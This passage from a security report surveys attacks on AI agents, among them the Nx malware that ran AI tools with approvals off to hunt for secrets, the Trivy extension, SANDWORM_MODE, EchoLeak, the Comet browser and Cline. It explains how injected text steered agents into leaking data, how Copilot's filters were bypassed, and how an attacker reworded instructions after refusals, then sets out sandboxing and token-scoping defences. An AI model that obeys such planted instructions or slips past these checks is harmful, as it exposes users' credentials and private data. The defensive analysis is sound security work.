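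Wiz, a cloud security company, found that more than 1,700 users had secrets published in this way. GitGuardian (2025) counted 2,349 different secrets in 1,079 of the repositories, and about half still worked when it checked. GitHub soon took the repositories down, but that didn't cancel the tokens in them. More than 24 hours later, almost 90% of the stolen GitHub tokens still worked. GitHub then revoked them in bulk, after which about 5% still worked.

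By then the attackers had used the tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 such repositories from at least 480 accounts, two-thirds of which belonged to organisations. GitGuardian counted 10,767 and found 82,901 secrets in them, of which 11,168 were valid. From 31 August, two compromised accounts were used to publish about 500 more repositories, all belonging to one organisation.

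Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes an attack on one company that began when an employee opened an editor with Nx Console. The script stole the employee's GitHub token. A group that Google tracks as UNC6426 used access to the company's GitHub to find credentials for an automated account that could deploy software to AWS. The account's AWS role could also create new roles, so the group created one with full administrator rights less than 72 hours after the token was stolen. The group then accessed stored files, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's repositories public. A token limited to a few repositories would have made it harder to find the credentials, and a deployment role that couldn't create administrators might have stopped the group from gaining full administrator rights.

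### How much the AI tools added to the Nx theft

The Nx script also looked for the AI command-line tools Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. When it found one, it started the tool with approval requests turned off and told it to search the disk and list the paths of promising files. The script used these lists to choose more files to upload.

The attackers changed the instructions as they released new versions. At first they listed file types and locations to search, many of them connected with cryptocurrency. Later they claimed that the agent was taking part in an authorised penetration test, in which a company hires someone to try to break into its systems, but Wiz found that mentioning penetration testing led to refusals. In another version, they just asked for configuration files.

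Most of these searches failed. GitGuardian found AI tools on 33% of the compromised systems. Of the 366 systems where the script targeted such tools, only 95 (26%) had the list it requested. Wiz found at least one AI tool on roughly half of victims' machines but estimated that theft through AI succeeded in under a quarter of cases.

GitGuardian suggests that many of the tools refused, and some did say they wouldn't help harvest credentials, but refusals explain only part of the failures. Wiz found that Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests and Gemini a smaller share. Other tools had run out of credit, lacked a working login or needed a person to accept the setting that turns off approvals. Almost a quarter of Gemini's runs failed because, by default, it could only open files in its working folder. Many searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned the same 14 or 15 harmless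 files.

The searches that worked found little of value. Wiz found fewer than 100 different valid secrets in over 20,000 uploaded files, compared with more than 2,000 verified secrets from the attack as a whole, so the AI tools contributed at most about 5%. The ordinary part of the script collected the GitHub tokens that exposed the private repositories. In its summary of its client's case, Google Cloud overstates the AI's role by saying that attackers used language models to move from a developer's machine to control of the cloud. According to Google's own detailed account, the malware itself took the GitHub token and used the AI tool only to attempt a file search.

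Wiz thinks attackers might use AI in malware because it is flexible and may get past software that looks for known malicious code. But the AI tools ran under the developer's account, so they could open only files that the script could already open. An ordinary program could also have searched for the file names in the first set of instructions. The attack is weak evidence that agents make malware more damaging, but better evidence that approval requests don't protect a laptop if any program on it can start the agent with those requests turned off.

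Limiting the tools to a working folder, as Gemini did, would have prevented most of the AI searches without depending on the model's judgement, but it would not have prevented the other 95% of the theft. Package managers that block installation scripts, which Google Cloud recommends, would have stopped both the AI searches and the rest of the theft.

### The Trivy extension and SANDWORM_MODE (attacks, February 2026)

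Six months later, an attacker reused the method in an extension for Trivy, Aqua Security's popular scanner for software flaws. In *Hackerbot-Claw*, Cohen (2026) traces the attack to a GitHub account whose profile described it as an autonomous security research agent. Cohen concludes that a person chose the targets and used a language model to do much of the work. On 28 February the attacker exploited a badly configured workflow to steal a token that covered Aqua Security's whole GitHub organisation, then published an altered version of the extension on OpenVSX, a marketplace for code editor extensions.

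When a developer opened a project, the extension tried to start five AI tools with approvals turned off and nothing showing on the screen. Its instructions, about 2,000 words long, presented the job as a compliance investigation. They told the tools to collect keys, cloud credentials and tokens and send them through every channel they could find, including email, Slack and ticketing systems.

The Nx script used the AI tools only to list files and carried out the theft itself, so it gained almost no extra access from them. The Trivy extension used the agent for the whole theft, which could give it access to services connected to the agent, such as Slack, as well as the developer's files.

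*CVE-2026-28353 Detail* (2026), in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists the extension's severity as 10.0, the highest possible score, which GitHub assigned. The score reflects how much harm the extension could do to a machine, not how many machines it harmed. NVD names only version 1.8.12, while OSV's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026) also lists 1.8.13 as malicious. Version 1.8.13 contained instructions for the agent to put the stolen data in a repository with a particular name, under the developer's own GitHub account. Cohen found no public repositories with that name, so perhaps nobody installed that version before it was removed. The marketplace has removed the extension. A company that allows only reviewed versions of extensions would have kept it out.

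Refusals in the Nx attack and in another part of the same campaign contradict Cohen's claim that coding agents with approvals turned off carry out such instructions without judging whether they are legitimate. In the second case, the attacker replaced a project's instruction file for Claude Code with hostile instructions, which Claude Code identified and refused. The attacker reworded the file 12 minutes later, and Claude Code refused again.

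SANDWORM_MODE, also from February, used a related method. It involved 19 npm packages whose names imitate those of real ones (SC Media, *SANDWORM_MODE*). The security company Endor Labs found that the malware adds a hostile MCP server to assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor, then uses prompt injection to manipulate them. The malware doesn't need to start the agent, because the developer will do so during normal work. The server may remain in the assistant's settings even after the developer deletes the package. A fixed list of permitted MCP servers would block the hostile server, but not the earlier theft of tokens.

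### A GitHub issue that exposes private repositories (demonstration, May 2025)

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how a stranger can use someone's agent without putting any software on that person's machine. The user has a public repository and a private one, and has connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's MCP server. The attacker opens an issue in the public repository, which anyone with a GitHub account can normally do. In the issue, the attacker asks for more information about the repository's author, including material from the author's other projects.

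Later, the user asks the agent to look at the open issues. The agent reads the attacker's text, opens the private repository and includes private details in a proposed change to the public one. Anyone can read the proposal. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* calls the case an example of the lethal trifecta.

According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the server worked on the user's own account, so it gave the agent access to private information. Invariant called the vulnerability critical, but GitHub had no faulty code to fix. The researchers considered it a design problem, according to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*. A user who checked each action could have stopped the leak, but the researchers suspected that many users choose "always allow".

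GitHub has since added several defences. In August 2025 it began scanning for secrets in tool calls that involve public repositories. This can catch a token or key, but a salary or a business plan has no standard format for a scanner to recognise. In December GitHub (2025) turned on a filter for injected content by default and introduced an optional Lockdown mode. According to GitHub's documentation, this mode hides issues and comments in public repositories from the agent if their author lacks push access (the right to change the code).

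Lockdown mode would have hidden the attacker's issue, but it also hides bug reports from ordinary users, which are often why a developer wants an agent to read the issues. According to Aikido (2026), faulty checks in versions before 1.0.3 could also let a malicious user past the filter. A token that covers only the public repository is a better solution, because the agent can still read strangers' bug reports but has no access to private code that it could leak.

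### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot (demonstration, June 2025)

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching the mail, files and chats that their accounts can open. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a way to make Copilot leak this data. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions. The employee doesn't have to open the email. When the employee later asks Copilot about a related subject, its search adds the email to the model's context, along with internal documents. The model follows the instructions and puts confidential text into the web address of an image. The image loads automatically, which sends the address and the text in it to the attacker.

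Microsoft had defences against each step, and Aim got past them all. A filter checked for injected instructions, so Aim worded the email as if it were meant for the employee and didn't mention AI. Copilot removed links to outside sites but missed one way of writing them. The page could load images only from approved addresses, but these included a Microsoft service that fetched outside content on request.

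Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, fixed it on its own servers and said it had affected no customers. Refusing to load any outside image or link would have closed this route. Excluding outside mail from Copilot's searches would also have worked, but then Copilot couldn't have helped with messages from customers.

How much an attacker could get through EchoLeak depends on how much the employee can read. If someone has shared a salary file with the whole company by mistake, an attacker could get it by emailing any employee who uses Copilot. Before Copilot, the attacker would have had to take over an account and find the file.

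### The Comet browser (demonstration, August 2025)

Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has a built-in agent that can act on sites where the user is logged in. Researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated an attack on it. They put instructions in a Reddit comment, behind a tag that hides text until a reader clicks on it, and then asked Comet to summarise the page.

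The agent followed the instructions in the hidden text. It looked up the user's email address on their Perplexity account page and requested a one-time code to log in to that account. It then opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, read the code, and posted the address and the code as a reply on Reddit. An attacker who saw the reply could have taken over the Perplexity account.

The limits that browsers place on scripts from other sites didn't stop the attack, because the agent opened each page as the user would. The one-time code didn't stop it either, since it protects an account only if nobody but the user can read the mailbox. The attacker could have used the same method to reach other services the user was logged in to, including a bank.

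Brave reported the flaw in July. Perplexity's first fix was incomplete, and after publishing its findings, Brave found that a later fix was also incomplete. Requiring the user's confirmation before the agent posted anything would probably have stopped this attack. Running the agent in a separate browser profile with no logins would have been more reliable, and the agent could still have summarised a public page.

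### OpenClaw (attacks and exposed installations, 2026)

OpenClaw runs all the time and can take instructions through messaging apps, so its owner doesn't have to be at the computer. Some owners have left the gateway, the part of the program that receives these instructions, open to connections from the whole internet. SecureLayer7's *ClawdBot VS Code Trojan Analysis and OpenClaw Security Risks* (2026) reports 34,969 such installations on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices.

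A stranger who gets control of a gateway can use whatever the owner has connected to the agent, without the owner doing anything. The Shodan count doesn't show how many of the gateways required a login or how many strangers got in. Allowing connections only from the same computer removes the exposure, but before version 2026.1.29 of OpenClaw, a user could still hand over control of the agent by clicking on an attacker's link. The control page would accept a gateway address from the link and send its access token there. The flaw is listed publicly as CVE-2026-25253, with a severity of 8.8.

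Attackers have also used OpenClaw's popularity to spread malware. SecureLayer7 describes a fake extension for the code editor VS Code, named after an earlier version of OpenClaw, that gave attackers remote access to Windows computers. The attack did not use the agent's own access, and the extension had only 21 installations before Microsoft removed it.

The hundreds of malicious skills that VirusTotal documented are a larger problem. Such a skill may tell the user or the agent to install a supposedly required program that is actually malware. Hudson Rock's *AI Agents’ Most Downloaded Skill Is Discovered to Be an Infostealer* warns that thieves now want not only passwords but also the agent's stored memories and transcripts, which can contain months of notes about the owner's work. A company can prevent most of these attacks by allowing only skills it has reviewed.

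On 17 February 2026, someone published a tampered version of Cline CLI, a coding assistant, that also installed OpenClaw without the user choosing it. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the tampered version was available for about eight hours.

This attack exploited a weakness in an agent that Cline itself ran. Cline had Claude sort new issues on GitHub and let it run shell commands, so anyone could put instructions for it in an issue's title. Claude's workflow had few permissions, but it shared a file cache with the workflow that published new versions. An attacker could plant files there that would run in the publishing workflow and expose its tokens. The researcher Adnan Khan reported this on 1 January, and Cline acted only when he made it public on 9 February. Cline then deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. It has since removed the AI workflows and says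 future ones won't have shell access.

The Hacker News (2026) describes the case as a supply chain attack. Cline says the impact was low and that OpenClaw is a legitimate program that poses no security risk. Installing OpenClaw doesn't connect it to the user's accounts, so the immediate harm was probably small. But a company that hadn't approved OpenClaw would still have found it on its developers' laptops, and the attacker could have chosen a different program.

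| Case | Access borrowed | What the user had to do | Control that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nx (attack) | The developer's files and GitHub login | Install Nx, or open an editor with Nx Console | Blocking installation scripts |
| Trivy extension (attack) | The developer's files and the agent's connected tools | Open a project with the altered extension installed | Allowing only reviewed versions of extensions |
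| GitHub issue (demonstration) | The user's private repositories | Ask about open issues, with approvals set to "always allow" | A token for the public repository only |
| EchoLeak (demonstration) | Everything the employee could read in Microsoft 365 | Ask Copilot a related question | No loading of outside images or links |
| Comet (demonstration) | The user's logged-in sites, including Gmail | Ask for a summary of a page | A browser profile without logins |
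| OpenClaw gateway (exposure) | Everything connected to the agent | Nothing, once the gateway was open | Connections from the same computer only |
| OpenClaw skills (attack) | The owner's files and passwords | Install the skill | Allowing only reviewed skills |

### How common these attacks are

Nobody knows how often attackers use other people's agents, because many victims never find out. Wiz contacted more than 50 organisations that the Nx attack had badly affected, and the vast majority hadn't known about it, even though the attack was unusually easy to notice. The attackers had put the stolen data in public repositories with a recognisable name. If an agent instead forwards a few emails to a stranger, nobody outside the company can see it, and the mail log shows only a message from the employee.

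Estimates of an attack's size can differ greatly, even when the attack is public. In May 2026, attackers published a tampered version of Nx Console. According to Nx (2026), it was available for 39 minutes. Microsoft, which runs the marketplace, first reported 28 installations, but StepSecurity (2026) reports that there may have been more than 6,000.

Most of the accounts come from companies with a commercial interest. Wiz, GitGuardian, Aim and Cohen's employer, Pillar Security, sell security products, and Brave competes with Perplexity. Their findings may still be right, and Wiz's figures weaken the more dramatic story of AI-powered malware. But a new way to attack an AI product is better publicity than another stolen password, so researchers have a reason to look for one and journalists have a reason to report it. The makers of the affected products have a reason to play attacks down, and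 outsiders can't check Microsoft's statement that EchoLeak affected no customers.

A count of published incidents can give demonstrations the same weight as attacks that had victims. The AI Incident Database includes both Invariant's demonstration, listed as *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), and a report on the Nx attack, but only the Nx attack had victims.

Google Cloud reports that compromised software packages such as Nx accounted for 3% of the cloud intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, handled in the second half of 2025. Stolen credentials accounted for 21% and phone calls that tricked staff for 17%. The comparison is rough because Mandiant's clients aren't typical companies and it doesn't count attacks through agents separately. The figures also predate OpenClaw's rapid growth and the Trivy attack, so the share that involves agents may have risen since.

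## Separating the agent from the user with accounts, sandboxes and virtual machines

Many of the losses in the previous two sections happened because an agent could open files or use logins unrelated to its task. A company can prevent this by running the agent somewhere those files and logins aren't available. The main options, from weakest to strongest, are the user's own account without administrator rights, a process sandbox, a separate account on the same computer, a virtual machine and a remote computer. A stronger option is harder to break out of, but it doesn't protect anything that someone shares with the agent.

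These options apply only to agents that run on the user's computer. In the EchoLeak demonstration, Copilot searched the mail on Microsoft's servers, so a sandbox on the employee's laptop would have made no difference.

### Removing local administrator rights

The weakest option is to run the agent under the user's account but remove the account's local administrator rights. With those rights, according to Netwrix's *AI agents can inherit local admin rights* (2026), an agent could install drivers and services, schedule tasks that run with the system's own rights, read login credentials from memory and disable the antivirus software.

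When an administrator starts an agent, it has standard rights by default and gets the administrator's full rights only if someone accepts a prompt. But a developer who accepts several prompts a day might well accept the agent's too. Netwrix, which sells software for removing administrator rights, writes as if the agent has them as soon as it starts.

The main drawback of removing administrator rights is inconvenience. Some tools need to write to a protected folder once, during installation, and Netwrix warns that removing the rights without providing for this leads to more helpdesk tickets. Endpoint privilege management (EPM) software solves the problem by giving administrator rights to a particular program instead of the user. The IT department can then let an installer run with administrator rights while the agent it installs has only standard rights.

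EPM can also block unapproved agents and limit which programs an approved agent may start, according to *Using Endpoint Privilege Management with local AI agents* by BeyondTrust, which sells EPM software. EPM identifies a program by features such as its publisher, location or file hash (a fingerprint of its contents). Agents written as scripts are harder to identify this way, because many of them run on the same underlying program and change often. BeyondTrust also says employees can install many personal agents if the company doesn't restrict developer tools.

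EPM does not stop an agent from misusing ordinary user rights. BeyondTrust acknowledges that EPM can't distinguish an agent working within those rights from the user. The bookkeeper's agent could still read the salary folder, email it to a stranger and delete the original. None of the incidents in the previous two sections clearly depended on local administrator rights. Removing those rights is still worthwhile, because it protects the operating system, the security software and other people's files on the same computer.

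### Process sandboxes

A process sandbox gives the agent, or the commands it runs, fewer rights than the user's other programs. When a program in the sandbox tries to open a file or connect to a network address, a control outside the agent checks the request against a policy. The same limits apply to any other programs that the sandboxed program starts.

Access checks have to run outside the agent because an attacker who controls the agent may be able to bypass checks inside it. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they examined enforced file access rules at the same privilege level at which they processed input. They also note that security rules in an agent's instruction files depend on the model following them, so text the agent reads later can override them.

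In June 2026 Microsoft announced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a software library that developers can use to put agents in sandboxes. The developer writes a policy listing the files and network addresses a job requires, and MXC translates it into the controls of Windows, macOS or Linux. Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of an agent that is updating a website. The agent can change the website's code and can read, but not change, the production server's configuration. If it tries to change the configuration because that would be the quickest way to finish, the container should block it. The agent also can't edit the policy.

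This kind of sandbox, which Microsoft calls process isolation, is fast because it doesn't start a second operating system. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) recommends it for coding agents, whose users need quick responses. But the sandbox shares the operating system's core, called the kernel, with every other program on the computer. A program that exploits a flaw in the kernel may be able to get out of the sandbox, and Microsoft notes that language models are becoming better at escaping sandboxes.

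A sandbox may also cover only part of an agent. GitHub Copilot's local sandbox uses MXC. According to *mxc agent containment* (2026), the preview covered only the shell commands Copilot ran, and users had to turn it on for each session. MCP servers had separate controls, so a hostile server like the one in the SANDWORM_MODE attack could have run outside the sandbox.

The coding agents Claude Code and Codex also have their own sandboxes. Claude Code's, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025, covers shell commands and the programs they start. By default, these can read most of the disk but write only to the working folder. Their network traffic goes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that allows connections only to approved domains. In Codex's usual mode for working on a project, commands can write to the project folder and temporary folders, and they have no network access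 unless the user allows it. Codex also has a read-only mode and a full-access mode that removes the restrictions.

In a case like PocketOS, Codex with these defaults would have blocked the deletion request to Railway, and Claude Code would have blocked it unless someone had approved Railway's address. A command in either sandbox might still have been able to read the token, because both allow reading outside the project.

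Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84% in its own use. The agent can do more without asking when the operating system limits the possible damage. That figure measures convenience and doesn't show how many attacks or accidents the sandbox prevents. In the Nx attack, Gemini's working-folder limit stopped some of the searches, which is more direct evidence that file limits can help.

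### A separate account and session

The next option is to give the agent its own account on the computer. When the agent opens a file, Windows then checks the agent's permissions instead of the user's. The agent can't normally open the user's browser profile or SSH keys, because they are in folders that other standard accounts can't read.

A separate account would probably also have prevented the reported loss of 48,218 files through a directory junction. Windows checks permissions on the files a junction leads to, so the agent would have needed permission to change the originals as well as the test copy.

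Microsoft began rolling out a preview of this arrangement, called the agent workspace, to volunteer testers in November 2025. The agent runs under a standard account in a separate Windows session with its own desktop. This limits its view of the user's desktop and lets the agent and the user work at the same time. The feature is off by default. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) explains that only an administrator can turn it on, and that doing so enables it for everyone who uses the computer.

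An agent in the workspace can request access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. At first, agents could read and write in all six once the feature was turned on. By December, Microsoft had added a setting for each agent, with the options "always allow", "ask every time" and "never". The choice applies to the six folders as a group. If the bookkeeper lets an agent get invoices from Downloads, the agent can also open any salary spreadsheet in Documents, and it can delete both.

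The agent can also open folders that every account on the computer can open, and it can run any application installed for all users. An administrator can prevent the agent from running an application by installing it only for specific users. MCP servers registered with Windows run inside the workspace by default, so the separation covers them too.

The workspace uses fewer resources than a full virtual machine, but in the preview, the computer wouldn't go to sleep while the Copilot agent had an active conversation. The agent also starts without the user's logins, so someone has to log it in to the payroll service for a payroll task. It can then misuse that login, whichever Windows account it runs under.

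In *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), Microsoft promises to fix flaws that let a program cross the boundaries on which the workspace is built, but it doesn't promise that an agent inside will act as intended. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Highlights Security Risks Introduced by New Agentic AI Feature* reports that Microsoft warned that prompt injection could still lead an agent to leak data or install malware, and advised people to turn the feature on only if they understood the risks.

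MXC offers other developers a similar arrangement, called session isolation. It keeps the agent away from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices, so the agent can't operate the user's unlocked password manager. The agent's account can be local or come from Entra, Microsoft's service for company logins. Either kind helps investigators tell the agent's actions from the user's. Microsoft planned to start with sessions that have no desktop, which suit background work but not an agent that has to click through the accounting program.

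An agent that uses Microsoft's new controls doesn't necessarily have its own account. In the coding example from Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, the agent runs in the user's session, and only its tool calls and code can run in containers. The part of the agent outside the containers may still have the user's rights.

### Virtual machines and remote computers

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system and disk. A program called a hypervisor uses features of the processor to keep it separate from the real computer. Malicious code that takes over the virtual machine's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the real computer's files. This makes a virtual machine a better choice than a process sandbox for running code from strangers.

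Virtual machines use more memory and take longer to start. They also need their own security updates and development tools, and the user has to get files in and out. Microsoft plans to add "micro-VMs" to MXC. These use a much smaller operating system to reduce the overhead, and Microsoft recommends them for agents that handle sensitive data or run untrusted code.

Developers on Windows can run Linux programs through the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL). Microsoft made WSL containers generally available in September 2026. Each container packages a Linux program with the files it needs. *WSL containers are generally available on Windows* (Pogorelec, 2026) says that administrators can use Intune, Microsoft's service for managing work computers, to turn the containers off or allow container images only from approved sources. BeyondTrust says that EPM doesn't monitor activity inside WSL, so a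 company that uses EPM to control agents also needs a policy on WSL.

The strongest option is to run the agent on a different computer. With Windows 365 for Agents, a company can rent a Windows computer in Microsoft's data centres for the agent. If an attacker takes over the agent, the company can delete that machine, and the employee's laptop is unaffected. But the agent needs a network connection, it can't use programs installed only on the laptop, and someone has to send it the files for each task. This is a lot of trouble if the agent only has to rename some documents, but reasonable if it works all day without supervision.

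Even this arrangement doesn't protect online accounts that the agent is logged in to. If the bookkeeper logs a remote agent in to the company mailbox, a malicious email can still lead the agent to forward confidential messages. The Comet demonstration would also have worked on a remote computer logged in to the user's Gmail and Perplexity accounts.

### Privacy permissions on a Mac

macOS can deny an application access to data that its user is allowed to open. BeyondTrust explains that administrators can use a configuration profile to block an agent from the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, and from contacts, calendars and the camera. They can also prevent it from recording the screen or controlling other applications. On Windows, a company needs a separate session or a sandbox to restrict ordinary desktop programs in a similar way.

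macOS privacy permissions protect only certain kinds of data. A developer's SSH keys and cloud credentials are usually in hidden folders in the home folder that these permissions don't cover, so an agent running under the same account can normally read them. When an agent runs in a terminal, the window in which developers type commands, macOS generally treats it as part of the terminal application. If the developer once gave the terminal access to the whole disk, the agent has that access too. Privacy permissions therefore work better for a desktop assistant than for a coding agent, which also needs a sandbox.

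### What Microsoft has released

Microsoft has not finished all the controls it has announced for agents on Windows. The table shows their status at the latest date for which there is clear information.

| Control | Status |
|---|---|
| Agent workspace | Preview for testers from November 2025 |
| MXC with process isolation | Generally available since October 2026 |
| MXC session isolation | Experimental in the preview code |
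| Micro-VMs in MXC | Planned as of June 2026; experimental in the preview code |
| Intune policies for agents and MXC | Preview in November 2026 |
| Windows 365 for Agents | Generally available by June 2026; MXC support planned |

MXC works only with agents whose developers have added support for it. In October these included Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw, while support for Claude Code was still to come (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*).

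When Microsoft released the preview code, it warned that no MXC profile should be treated as a security boundary yet, because some of the policies it generated allowed too much. On Windows, the preview also couldn't block particular folders or filter network traffic by address. General availability suggests that Microsoft now considers MXC ready for use, but a company should still check the version it installs. An administrator can tell the agent to open a harmless file outside its permitted folders and to connect to an address that isn't on its allowed list, then confirm that both attempts fail.

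The Intune preview also deals with agents that employees install without approval. According to Burgerhout (2026), in *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, Intune detects agents on company computers and marks any computer with an unapproved agent as noncompliant. Entra then blocks that computer from company data. Approved agents run under Intune policies and in MXC containers. This could be the most useful of the new controls for a large company, because it doesn't depend on each employee choosing the right settings. But Burgerhout notes that nearly everything in the November announcements was still in preview, and advises against including the private previews in a rollout plan.

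### How separation fails

The easiest way to give an agent files to work on is to share a whole folder. If a bookkeeper shares Documents with a virtual machine, the agent can delete everything in Documents, however secure the virtual machine is. Synchronisation can then copy the deletions to the cloud and the user's other computers. Giving the agent a copy of the files for one task limits the loss to that copy.

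**Credentials inside the sandbox.** Developers often give a sandboxed agent their SSH keys or cloud credentials so that it can upload code or test a service. The sandbox still protects the laptop, but the agent can do anything those credentials allow on other machines. At PocketOS, for example, isolating the laptop's files would have helped only if it had kept the agent from getting the token.

Access to a powerful program outside the sandbox can have the same effect. For example, an agent that can send instructions to Docker, a program for running containers, may be able to start a container with access to the laptop's whole disk.

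**Broad network access.** A network rule usually allows or blocks an address without checking whose account the agent is using there. If a company allows access to GitHub so that the agent can download code, the agent may also be able to upload files to an attacker's repository. The Nx attackers published stolen data on GitHub, and the EchoLeak researchers sent data out through an approved Microsoft service. Companies can reduce this risk by downloading the necessary packages to an internal server and allowing the agent to connect only to that server.

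When a sandbox blocks something a developer needs, turning it off is the quickest solution, and the developer may forget to turn it back on. Malware like the Nx script could also start an agent without its sandbox if the user is allowed to. A company therefore needs to set the sandbox policy centrally and prevent users from overriding it. It also needs a quick way to approve reasonable exceptions, or employees will look for a different agent.

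### A configuration for a coding agent

Suppose a developer wants an agent to work on the company's website. The developer uses a Windows 11 laptop without administrator rights. The company runs the whole agent, including its MCP servers, in a process sandbox. The developer gives the agent its own copy of the repository, reviews the finished work, and then uploads it from outside the sandbox.

| Resource | Agent's access | Damage it can still do |
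|---|---|---|
| Its copy of the repository | Read and write | Delete the copy, or add faulty or malicious code |
| Development tools | Read and run | Slow the laptop down |
| Server configuration, with passwords removed | Read only | Reveal how the servers are set up |
| The model provider's service | Connect | Send code and configuration to the provider |
| Internal package server | Download only | Install a malicious package, if the server has one |
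| Other files, browser sessions, SSH keys and cloud credentials | None | None, unless it escapes from the sandbox |

This configuration would have prevented the deletions in the PocketOS and Grigorev cases, because the agent would have had no cloud credentials and no connection to the hosting company. If the agent installed a package like the altered version of Nx, the package's script would run in the sandbox, where it could steal little except the website's code. But the sandbox wouldn't help if the developer installed the same package outside it.

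The agent could still leak the code through the model provider. An attacker could inject an instruction to upload files using the attacker's own key for that provider. The network rule would allow this because the agent uses the same address for its normal work. A proxy that accepts only the company's key would block the upload.

A more serious risk is that the developer will run the agent's code outside the sandbox. If the agent has added a malicious command to a test or build script, that command will run with all the developer's rights. Some files in a repository can run without the developer starting them directly, such as Git hooks, which are scripts that run when someone saves or uploads changes. The company should make these files read-only for the agent, as Codex does by default with the folder where Git normally keeps its hooks. The developer should also run tests in the sandbox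 and read the changes before using them anywhere else.

Faulty code can also get through the review and reach the live website, where it could expose customers' data. The sandbox can't prevent this, because changing the website is the agent's job. If the developer stops uploading the agent's work by hand, the agent will need a connection to the code-hosting service and a token. It could then damage anything that token lets it change.

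## Limiting credentials and tools to the task

Once a sandboxed coding agent has a token for uploading its work to a code-hosting service, the sandbox no longer limits what the agent can do on that service. Blocking the agent's connection to the service would also stop the uploads, so the company has to restrict the token's permissions or check each request before it reaches the service.

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured how much a narrower token reduces harmful actions. In 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments, five small language models read content with a planted instruction and chose their next action. The test system sent each request to the service under a broad token, then restored the data and sent the same request under three narrower arrangements. Depending on the model, between 8.9% and 37.8% of the decisions led to a harmful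 action under the broad token, compared with none under the narrower arrangements.

The planted instructions misled the models equally often in every arrangement, because the request was the same each time. The models chose 2,054 actions outside their tasks. With the broad token, the service carried out 1,649 of these, and the rest failed for other reasons.

The zero is unsurprising because each scenario came with a list of permitted actions and the service refused everything else. It also accepted every request on the list. A narrow scope is therefore fairly easy to enforce but harder to write.

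### Acting as the user or under its own account

An agent can act as the user through a delegated token, or it can use an agent identity with its own permissions. The choice affects who can use the agent's access and what the logs record.

| | Delegated token | Agent identity |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | At most the user's own | Whatever administrators grant, possibly more than the user has |
| Name in the service's log | The user, plus the agent if the service records it | The agent, plus the user if the service records it |
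| When the employee leaves | Should stop working when the company closes the account | Keeps working until someone disables it |
| Overnight work | Needs a token that outlasts the user's session | Runs under the agent's own permissions |

In July 2026 Microsoft recommended giving every agent its own identity, a written purpose and a named owner. It warned that teams often can't tell whether an agent is using its own permissions, a user's or both. After an incident, the logs may record which tool the agent called but not who authorised the action.

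A separate identity shows which agent acted, but a person still has to answer for the action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that a company should be able to trace every significant action to a person and check that it was within what that person delegated. The employee who set the task can answer for the request, and the agent's owner can answer for its permissions and settings. If the log contains only the employee's name, the employee appears responsible for both, and for anything a stranger's email led the agent to do.

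**Several people sharing one agent.** Suppose ten people in finance share an agent whose account can read the payroll folder because two of them need that access. The other eight can then get payroll figures by asking the agent, just as employees could get source code from Goel's in-house assistant. To prevent this, the company should allow an action only if both the agent and the person asking have permission. If the agent can open eight folders and a clerk can open five, with three in common, the agent should open only those three for the clerk.

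The on-behalf-of tokens that Goel discusses make this check possible because they record whose authority the agent is using. The agent also needs separate memory for each user, or it may tell the clerk something it read for the payroll manager. In a group chat, a clerk's message could steer the agent while it is working with the manager's permissions. It is safer to give each conversation only one person's authority.

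Having several agents share one password or key is also a bad idea. Microsoft points out that this makes the agents hard to tell apart in the logs and their access slower to revoke. If an administrator cancels the key to stop one agent, the others stop too.

### Five levels of restriction

A company can restrict an agent at five levels, from the tools it has to the authority it passes to sub-agents. The table shows how each level applies to the bookkeeper's invoice task.

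| Level | Restriction | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read mail, read files and write spreadsheets, but not send mail or run commands | The agent reads the salary folder |
| Step | No more access to mail once the agent has the invoices | The agent reads the wrong mail before then |
| Arguments | Only last month's mail from suppliers, the invoices folder and one spreadsheet | A supplier's invoice contains a false figure |
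| Data returned | Supplier, date and total, without bank details | The total is wrong |
| Sub-agents | The helper that reads PDFs gets the attachments and no tools | The helper misreads an invoice |

Removing a tool works best when software outside the agent enforces the removal. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes running an agent in a compartment of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. The kernel connects the compartment only to the functions the task needs, so an attacker who takes over the agent can't call any others.

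Restricting arguments is harder because most services' permissions don't cover them. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who wants an agent to send $100 to Bob. An ordinary scope in OAuth, the usual system for delegated tokens, can let the agent make transfers but doesn't specify the amount or the recipient. The bank could offer a permission for transfers up to $500, but it can't prepare one for every possible payment. Some amounts also depend on information that isn't available yet, such as the balance of an account at another bank.

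A fixed list of permitted recipients can block legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a gateway with such a list on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simulated services while attackers hide instructions in the data. Two current models each faced 20 combinations of task and attack. No attack succeeded even without the gateway, though the gateway did block seven calls that the models made on the attacker's behalf. Without an attack, the gateway reduced task completion from 100% to 80% because it refused a legitimate first payment to a new payee. Fraudulent payments often go to new payees too, so asking a person would be better here than allowing or refusing the payment automatically.

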